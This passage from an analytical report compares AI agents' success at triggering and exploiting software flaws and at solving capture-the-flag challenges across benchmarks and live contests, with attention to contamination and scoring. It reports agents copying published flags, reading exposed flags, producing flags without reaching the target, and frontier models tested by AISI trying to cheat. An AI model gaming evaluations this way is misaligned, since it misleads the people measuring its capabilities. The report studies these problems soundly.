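For the last row of the table, the researchers took the 20 tasks that Codex had exploited and rebuilt the programs with stack canaries, randomised code addresses and other common protections. Codex then exploited only two. In both, it avoided the protected return addresses by corrupting other writable data.

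A fall from 20 to 2 exaggerates the effect, because the researchers selected tasks on which Codex had already succeeded. Some of those successes were lucky, and a rerun would have lost them even without the protections. The three repeated runs give an idea of how many. They produced 7 exploits on 5 tasks. With three runs per task there are 60 ways to pair two runs on the same task, and the published averages imply that 12 of these pairs contain at least one exploit. Each exploit belongs to two pairs, so the number of pairs in which both runs succeeded is

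7 × 2 − 12 = 2.

Those two pairs account for 4 of the 14 appearances, so when Codex had exploited a task in one run, another run succeeded only 29% of the time. At that rate, a plain rerun of the 20 tasks would have produced about six exploits. The protections probably stopped some attacks, but the fair comparison is closer to six exploits against two. This estimate rests on only five exploited tasks, and Wijayadi and colleagues caution that the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of hardening.

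### Triggering flaws with and without source

GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 triggered 88% and 85% of the flaws in CyberBinGym. The nearest models with CyberGym scores are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI reported 81.8% for GPT-5.5 in June 2026, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, and the score tracker LLM Stats lists 78.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. Each binary-only score is about 6 points higher than the earlier model's CyberGym score.

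The benchmarks differ in at least six ways besides source access, so this result doesn't mean that removing the source made the task easier. The last column of the table is a judgement about which score each difference probably raises.

| Difference | CyberGym | CyberBinGym | Probably raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6, Opus 5 | Binary score |
| Hint | Written description | Patched copy of the program | Binary score |
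| Feedback | Sanitizer reports | Ordinary crashes, debugger, comparison with the patched copy | Unclear |
| Tasks | 1,507, lightly filtered | 100, with extra weight on rare flaws and complex cases | Source score |
| Scoring | Any crash that the fix removes | The expected failure only | Source score, slightly |
| Budget and scaffold | Chosen by each tester | Up to 1,000 model calls in the developer's own agent | Unclear |

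The scaffold alone can matter more than any gap between these scores. Tencent (2026) reached 84.0% on CyberGym with the open-weight model GLM-5.1, while Zhipu, the model's developer, had published 68.7% for it in Claude Code. Tencent had to correct its test along the way because its system had been receiving feedback from the patched build, which CyberGym's rules don't allow. CyberBinGym gives agents that feedback by design.

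To limit the effect of the hint, we can look at the runs in which Codex had only the vulnerable binary. It triggered 11 of 20 flaws (55%), which is compatible with a true rate of about 32% to 77%. The agent had neither a patch nor a description, so the task was harder than CyberGym's in two respects, whereas the task with the patched copy was easier in one. For GPT-5.6, losing the source could therefore lower the success rate by anything from nothing to roughly 25 percentage points. Giving the agent the vulnerable binary and a description but no patch would match CyberGym's standard task much better, but Wijayadi and colleagues don't report that test.

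High scores could also hide a difference between working with and without source code. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview scored similarly on security benchmarks that both had nearly saturated, even though Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. When a model triggers more than 80% of the flaws in both settings, source code can add little to its score, though it may still save time and money.

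Weaker models may lose more than stronger ones when source code is unavailable. The closest source-level result for Kimi K3 is from CyberBench, Vals AI's (2026) test of finding and patching security bugs (patching normally requires source code). Kimi scored 75.2%, only a point behind GPT-5.6 Sol. On CyberBinGym's stripped programs, it triggered 24 percentage points fewer flaws than GPT-5.6. This wider gap would fit the SRE-Bench finding that missing names hurt weaker models most. But the tasks are different, and CyberBench scores are so close together that the test may not detect a gap between these models.

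### Exploiting flaws when the source is available

If missing source code caused most of the drop from triggers to exploits, the drop should shrink when agents have the source. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) gave agents nearly everything CyberBinGym withholds, including the source code, a description of the flaw and a working trigger. The agent only has to turn that trigger into an exploit.

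The original benchmark has 898 tasks: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine) and 193 in the Linux kernel. Most of the ordinary programs come from CyberGym's collection, so they are the best match for CyberBinGym. To succeed, an agent must obtain a protected flag and use the intended flaw. A separate judging agent reads the log to check that the intended flaw was used. On 58 logs that human experts had also labeled, one of the two judging agents matched every human label and the other matched 56.

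With a two-hour limit and the usual protections disabled, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws (17%) and GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13%). GPT-5.4 exploited 54, and the other four models exploited at most 15 each. The next table compares the results on ordinary programs with the same models' CyberGym scores and binary-only results.

| Files supplied | Model | Triggered | Exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
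| Source and binary | Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% | 107 of 520 (21%) |
| Source and binary | GPT-5.5 | 81.8% | 71 of 520 (14%) |
| Source and binary | GLM-5.1 | 68.7% | 4 of 520 (1%) |
| Stripped binaries | GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Stripped binaries | Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| Stripped binaries | Kimi K3 | 64% | 0 of 100 |

The drop from triggering flaws to exploiting them is about as steep with source code as without it. GLM-5.1 is the clearest case because both of its results come from Claude Code. It triggered more than two thirds of the flaws in CyberGym but exploited almost none in ExploitGym, even when given the trigger. Kimi K3 shows nearly the same pattern on stripped binaries.

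The exploit columns aren't fully comparable, because CyberBinGym accepts an exploit of any flaw, while the ExploitGym column counts only exploits of the intended one. Across all of ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, 90 of them through a flaw other than the intended one. If the same proportion held in ordinary programs, counting every flag would raise its rate there from 14% to about 24%. That is slightly above the 20% that GPT-5.6, a newer model, reached on CyberBinGym, so source code may still help somewhat with exploitation. The gap is far too small to explain why most triggers don't become exploits.

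Opus 5 exploited 6% of tasks on the binary-only CyberBinGym. On open-source targets, it produced complete exploits for 0.5% of programs in Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, where it had to find its own flaw, and in 24% of runs on ExploitBench, where it had the patch. Since the binary-only result lies between those two, how exploitable the chosen flaws are and how much the agent knows about them at the start evidently matter much more than having source code.

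Protections also reduced exploitation sharply when agents had the source. Wang, Schiller and colleagues reran only the tasks that each model had exploited, with protections on. On ordinary programs, GPT-5.5's exploits fell from 71 to 10, GPT-5.4's from 38 to 2 and Mythos Preview's from 107 to 25. The models succeeded again on 5% to 23% of these tasks, a range that includes Codex's 2 of 20 on stripped binaries. This experiment has the same selection problem as the CyberBinGym experiment, so its figures also overstate the effect.

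Many failures had nothing to do with reading code. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up after a brief look because they decided a flaw couldn't be exploited. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes per task and solved fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6. Of the two models tested with a six-hour limit, only the stronger one, Mythos Preview, benefited from more time. It reached 204 exploits, while Opus 4.6 reached 16.

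Scores have risen since. In June 2026, OpenAI reported 39.5% on ExploitGym for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version built for security work, and 25.95% for what was evidently the standard GPT-5.5. The second figure is 233 of 898 tasks, almost twice as many as Wang, Schiller and colleagues counted for the same model, so OpenAI presumably used a larger budget, a better scaffold or a looser definition of success. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6-Cyber does better still. ExploitGym now has 869 tasks. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on both ExploitGym and ExploitBench.

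OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes the same obstacle. In an internal test called VulnLMP, the model spent days looking for unknown flaws in browsers and other well-protected software whose source code it could read. It found credible memory errors and turned some into primitives, but never completed a full attack. OpenAI concluded that the main bottleneck was "exploit development judgement", which includes deciding which leads deserve more work and turning a crash into control over memory.

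### Closed-source products

All these benchmarks use open-source programs, even when they hide the source. A model may have been trained on the original code, and it may recognise a library even after the names are removed. Commercial programs whose source was never public are a cleaner test of binary-only work, but much of the evidence about them comes from developers' own accounts.

*Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) provides some of the few counts, from tests of agents on 20 Windows components that offer services to other programs. The components contain 64 functions through which an outside program can reach a flaw. Standard coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, found 49 of them (77%) in the worst configuration. SLYP, the paper's own system, found all 64. It gives the model tools for exploring binaries and running a debugger, and confirms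 each suspected flaw by causing a crash. The best conventional analysis program found at most 35 and raised many false alarms.

These results suggest that better tools can close much of the remaining gap in finding flaws in closed-source code. Lee and colleagues also report that the choice of model and tools both made a material difference. But they designed SLYP and the benchmark together, which may favour the system, and they measured crashes rather than exploits. A model that finds every flaw in these components could still fail at the stage where agents struggled in CyberBinGym.

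Developers' case reports are more dramatic but harder to interpret. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in V8 that an attacker could combine to corrupt memory and escape the browser's sandbox. Google fixed the problem and gave it a public identifier, which is good evidence that it was real. But V8 is open source, so the case provides no evidence about binary-only work. OpenAI also reported serious flaws in a popular mobile operating system and a widely used database. The published summary doesn't name these products, and parts of them may also be open source.

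A confirmed flaw proves that a model succeeded at least once, with whatever help it had. Estimating a solve rate also requires knowing how many targets the developer tried, how many runs failed, how much the researchers guided the model, and which files it could read. Developers have more reason to publish successes than to list the targets where the model found nothing. Anthropic calls its search for unknown flaws with Mythos Preview a qualitative evaluation, useful for showing what a model can do but not for measuring it precisely.

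Outsiders can't easily repeat the work either. When OpenAI tested its models on requests from security researchers, the standard version of GPT-5.6 completed 1.5% of them and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues left OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any ExploitGym task.

FrontierCyber, a benchmark from Irregular, asks agents to find and exploit unknown flaws in current off-the-shelf software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%), including 4 of 67 hard ones and none of the 9 in the top category. The flaws it found include one that let users with read-only access change or delete data in a widely deployed database system, and another that let a malicious app read other apps' private data on a common mobile operating system. Reported without the success rate, these two findings would make the model seem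 able to break into almost anything. OpenAI's summary of the results doesn't separate the products by whether their source code is public.

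## Unseen competitions, memorised answers and shortcuts

Published solutions have probably inflated agents' scores on old CTF challenges, but they can't explain most of the rise since 2024. Agents now also solve many challenges written after their training data ended, including pwn challenges. No study has compared old and new challenges within each category, so the inflation in each is unknown.

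### How an answer can reach the agent

After a contest, players publish write-ups that explain how they solved a challenge and often include its flag. A write-up may be in a model's training data, which is called contamination, or an agent with internet access may find it during the test. Sometimes a badly prepared test leaves the flag in a place where the agent can read it. The grader accepts the flag in all of these cases.

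Memorised flags are a bigger problem in rev than in pwn or web. A rev program usually contains its own flag, so a tester has to rebuild the program to change it. In pwn and web, the flag usually sits on a server, where a tester can replace it, as Fujiwara and colleagues did. But a model can still use a memorised method when the flag is new, and the distinctive names in source code may make an old challenge easier to recognise, so it is hard to predict whether contamination helps more with compiled programs or with source code. When Benkraouda and colleagues renamed or reworded rev challenges, models still solved most of the ones they had solved before.

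Looking up answers can matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on how the tester sets up the agent. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, searched its Cybench logs and found that GPT-5 had used an online solution in three cases and o3 in one. It found no cases for nine other models. The center estimates that such solves make up at least 0.3% of its Cybench logs.

*CTFusion* reports a far larger effect on NYU CTF Bench. Its researchers gave D-CIPHER a search tool and told it to begin every plan with a web search. The solve rate rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, or 62 more solves across three models. The logs contained 71 attempts to use an existing answer, 63 of which involved copying a flag, so lookups could account for nearly all of the gain. Human players also search first, but during a live contest they find general techniques rather than the solution.

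Newer models also look for shortcuts. All five frontier models tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI reads the logs by hand before publishing a capability result, and knows of no cheating in its published scores that this review missed.

### Old challenges compared with live contests

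CTFusion tested agents on unseen challenges by entering them in five online contests in July and August 2025: CubeCTF, UIUCTF, WWCTF, SekaiCTF and scriptCTF. It ran three models in both EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, with three attempts per challenge and about $3 per attempt. All the agents shared one team account. A relay hid each agent's solves from the others and passed only the first correct flag to the organisers, so the experiment barely affected the scoreboard.

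The researchers then ran the same agents on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench. The counts below come from the published percentages, which imply 176 live challenges.

| Model and agent | Live contests, of 176 | NYU CTF Bench, of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, EnIGMA | 17 (9.7%) | 35 (19.4%) |
| GPT-4.1, D-CIPHER | 9 (5.1%) | 26 (14.4%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, EnIGMA | 9 (5.1%) | 22 (12.2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, D-CIPHER | 9 (5.1%) | 19 (10.6%) |
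| Gemini 2.5 Flash, EnIGMA | 12 (6.8%) | 31 (17.2%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, D-CIPHER | 10 (5.7%) | 23 (12.8%) |
| All runs combined | 6.3% | 14.4% |

Every combination did at least twice as well on the old challenges. Contamination is one possible reason, since write-ups for the NYU challenges had been online for years. The other is that the live challenges may be harder. To check this, *CTFusion* compares the weights that CTFtime, a site that ranks teams, assigns to each contest. The average weight is 39.6 for the live contests and 31.6 for the NYU contests, which the researchers consider broadly similar. But the weights reflect participation, results and community votes for a whole contest, so they are a poor guide to how hard its challenges are.

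The live contests were also uneven. At SekaiCTF, five of the six combinations received no rank, which evidently means they solved nothing. Leaving that contest out would raise the live solve rate to at most 7.8%, so one very hard event doesn't explain the gap. The other four live contests could still have been harder than a student contest.

In another experiment, the researchers tried to separate memory from difficulty by telling D-CIPHER to rely on its own reasoning and not use any prior knowledge of a challenge. With this instruction, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash together solved 35 of 360 NYU challenges, down from 49. Taken at face value, this drop would explain about half of the gap between their results on old and live challenges in D-CIPHER.

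I would be wrong to treat that as a measurement of contamination, however.

The instruction may also have made the agent less likely to use legitimate general knowledge, and a model can't reliably separate recall from reasoning. Even if the instruction had no effect, a difference this large between two separate samples would occur by chance about one time in ten.

CTFusion breaks down results by category only for the NYU challenges. The agents solved 18% of the challenges in rev, 11% in pwn, 18% in web and 10% in cryptography. They solved 15% of pwn and rev challenges combined, compared with 14% of all the others. Without the same breakdown for the live contests, we can't tell whether solve rates on new challenges fell more or less in the binary categories than in the others.

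The researchers also found broken challenges in the NYU benchmark and couldn't restore 11 of them, including five pwn challenges. The totals suggest that these five were among the 39 pwn challenges counted in earlier studies. If so, the pwn scores in those studies were slightly too low. For example, D-CIPHER's 5 solves with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be 15% of the working challenges instead of 13%.

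The agent's script often waited for output that the target program never sent, which stalled the run and caused some of the pwn failures. Across all categories, stalled programs ended 30% of failed attempts. This suggests a problem with the scaffold, which would hurt agents on old and new challenges alike.

### Whether the agent earned the flag

Unlike a solve rate, a log can show how an agent got a flag. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined 1,435 attempts at 240 challenges from four benchmarks. They ran six models in D-CIPHER, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a limit of $3 per attempt. Separate runs of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol served as judges, labelling each step of an attempt and looking for an attack on the target before the flag first appeared.

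The agents recovered 1,056 flags. They executed an attack before recovering 72.9% of them. For another 10.9%, human reviewers confirmed that the agent had worked out the flag by reasoning, without a visible attack. The remaining 16.2% had neither an executed attack nor confirmed reasoning behind them. The table gives the median across the six models for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Runs that recovered the flag | Share of those flags with an executed attack |
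|---|---|---|
| CTFTiny | 86% | 86% |
| Hack The Box | 87% | 81% |
| InterCode-CTF | 79% | 64% |
| Cybench | 36% | 62% |

Counting only executed attacks lowered every model's score by 17 to 23 percentage points and changed their ranking. That standard is probably too strict for rev, where working out the flag from what a program does is a valid solution. On one InterCode rev challenge, all six models derived the flag correctly without executing an attack. Milner and colleagues don't give the shares by category, and comparing rev with pwn on executed attacks alone would be unfair to rev.

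Memory and lookups seem to explain few of the unsupported flags. The researchers attribute 151 to direct exposure of the flag and 17, or 1.6% of all recovered flags, to recall or an outside source. But their method detects copied answers better than remembered techniques. If a model recalls how to solve an old challenge and then carries out the attack, the solve counts as genuine, so the 1.6% does not measure how much contamination raises scores.

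Exposure is also hard to define on easy challenges. Loot Stash, a Cybench reverse-engineering task, stores its flag as readable text, and finding that text is the intended solution. The researchers acknowledge that even a human reviewer can't always tell a simple solution from a shortcut.

The paper's Cybench results are far below the nearly perfect scores Anthropic has reported. The low spending limit and the scaffold may be partly responsible, but some targets were also unreachable. In both runs the paper describes in detail, the agent couldn't connect to what it was supposed to attack or download, but produced the flag anyway. Connection failures make shortcuts more likely, so the share of unsupported flags in this study can't be applied to Anthropic's tests.

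Security researchers reviewed 92 cases without seeing the judges' verdicts, and mostly agreed with them. They agreed with 72 of the 77 verdicts that an attack was genuine (93.5%) and 13 of the 15 verdicts that the agent hadn't demonstrated one (86.7%), though 15 is a small sample of suspected shortcuts. If the same error rates applied to all the verdicts, the share of flags with an executed attack would fall only from 73% to about 70%. People also reviewed all 127 flags that first appeared in an agent's reasoning, and judged that the agent had derived 115 of them and recalled nine.

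### Live contests in 2025

New contests largely remove the problem of published answers, but their difficulty varies widely. Anthropic entered Claude in seven security competitions in 2025. At Hack The Box's AI vs Human event in March, Claude solved 19 of 20 challenges on its own after a researcher started it. In April, it solved no challenges at PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier, two of the hardest contests.

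The contests must have differed greatly in difficulty, because a month of progress can't explain a fall from 95% to zero. Like Claude, about 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF solved nothing. The results also don't indicate a special weakness with compiled programs. The Hack The Box event consisted of cryptography and reverse engineering, and five of the eight AI teams solved 19 challenges, according to Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025). PlaidCTF included web attacks as well as binary exploitation and reverse engineering, and Claude failed at all of them.

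The environment mattered too. At Cyber Apocalypse, a larger 2025 contest, the best AI agent solved only 20 of 62 challenges. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* notes that many of the challenges required interaction with outside machines, while most of the agents were designed to work locally. Pwn challenges usually require this interaction, but many rev challenges don't.

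The NeuroGrid competition in November 2025 allows a better comparison because AI-assisted and human-only teams faced the same 36 challenges. The best AI team solved 32 and the best human team solved all 36, according to Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*. In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025), an entrant, identifies the three challenges that no AI team solved as two pwn challenges and one blockchain challenge. 0ca's agent came fifth. It solved all four rev challenges, including the hard one, but only the two easiest of the four pwn challenges.

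This is the clearest sign from a live contest that pwn was harder than rev for agents, though it rests on very few challenges. If the three unsolved challenges had been a random draw from the 36, at least two would have been pwn about 3% of the time. At least two would have shared a category, whichever it was, about a quarter of the time, assuming four challenges per category. 0ca suspects that the tools were the cause, because long debugger output fills the model's context window.

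Humans also supervised the AI teams at NeuroGrid. 0ca solved nothing by hand but told agents to try again when they gave up. On five challenges, 0ca worked more interactively with a coding assistant. The contest therefore tested the people directing the agents as well as the agents.

Hack The Box also compares solve rates by category, but its rev result is ambiguous. AI teams solved rev challenges at 2.17 times the human rate, which Hack The Box associates with elite teams. The average ratio was 1.69 among the top 5% of teams and 3.2 among all teams, so the agents' advantage in rev was above average if the 2.17 figure describes elite teams and below average if it describes all teams.

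*STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) reports that its agent beat every human team at an easier contest that month at Florida State University. It solved 26 challenges in four hours, two more than the next team. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes another contest in which an autonomous agent nearly matched the top human teams. The agents in that study commonly failed when they had to wait for a service, work through several steps in a browser or inspect something gradually. These difficulties with interaction affect web challenges as well as pwn.

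### Live contests in 2026

By spring 2026, agents could solve almost everything at easy and medium contests. At BSidesSF, 16 teams solved every challenge, whereas only the winner had come close the year before. Include Security reports that the top ten teams automated the whole process. The company's own contestant gave Claude Code a one-line instruction and occasionally steered it. In *24 Hours, 40 Challenges*, the developer Qiushi reports that their group of agents solved 40 of 44 challenges at BearcatCTF in 24 hours without supervision and came 20th of 362 teams.

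Memorised solutions can't explain these results, although familiarity with similar challenges probably helped. In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* (2026), OtterSec complains that an author can spend months on a novel challenge and then see a model released the day before the contest solve it in one attempt.

At harder contests with many pwn and rev challenges, agents' work is more difficult to separate from people's. In *ritsec 2026*, contest organiser sylvie (2026) reports that many players concluded after the 2026 DiceCTF qualifier that placing well without AI had been impossible. The DEF CON qualifier in May allowed AI as long as people led the effort. CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026) describes a team of about 73 people that solved 20 challenges and came 28th of 686. The team's score is weak evidence of what an agent could have done alone, so it isn't comparable with Claude's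 zero in 2025.

One of that contest's rev challenges was a radio recording with no compiled program to analyse, so a category label can be misleading even in a contest known for binary work. The team gave the recording to agents after people had run out of ideas, and the agents tried many possible encodings without success.

In July, an AI entrant came 18th in the general division finals of CODEGATE, a major Korean contest. 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, attributes this to weaker strategy and judgement on complex problems. But the article also credits the winners' success to combining several AI models, so the entrant was competing against people aided by AI.

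In April, Include Security judged that agents still couldn't solve most hxp and DEF CON challenges on their own. GPT-6 Astra and the other models that now lead on SRE-Bench came out after that, and none of these contest reports includes results for them.

### How much of the rise is skill

The best evidence for pwn comes from Fujiwara and colleagues, whose two agents solved 39% and 57% of challenges newer than the models' training data. In the CTFusion tests of mid-2025, agents solved only 6% of new challenges across all categories. The difference is too large to attribute to memorised answers. It shows that agents improved, but not by how much, because Fujiwara's agents also had more time per attempt, and the scaffolds and contests differed.

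SRE-Bench serves the same purpose for rev, since it uses programs written from scratch. There is less evidence of this kind for source-level categories, because most contest reports give only an overall total. Agents' progress on unseen tasks is therefore at least as well documented for compiled programs as for source code. That doesn't mean that contamination inflated source-level scores more than binary ones.

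Contest trends can't supply the missing evidence. In Hack The Box's annual team competition, the number of teams that solved everything rose from 2 in 2024 to 3 in 2025 and 15 in 2026. The median solve time, measured from the start of the event, fell from 26 hours in 2024 to 13.8 hours in 2026. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* points out that the challenges, participants, preparation and tools all changed over that period. Of the top 25 teams in 2026, 17 used agents, but strong teams may have been quicker to adopt them.

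When players use AI, first solve time also becomes a less reliable measure of human difficulty, because a short time may reflect an agent's help. Contests that ban AI could provide a cleaner baseline. LakeCTF banned it in 2026 and was the first major open contest with a full ban, according to one of its founders, quoted by EPFL. Researchers could give agents the same challenges after the contest, but before write-ups appear.
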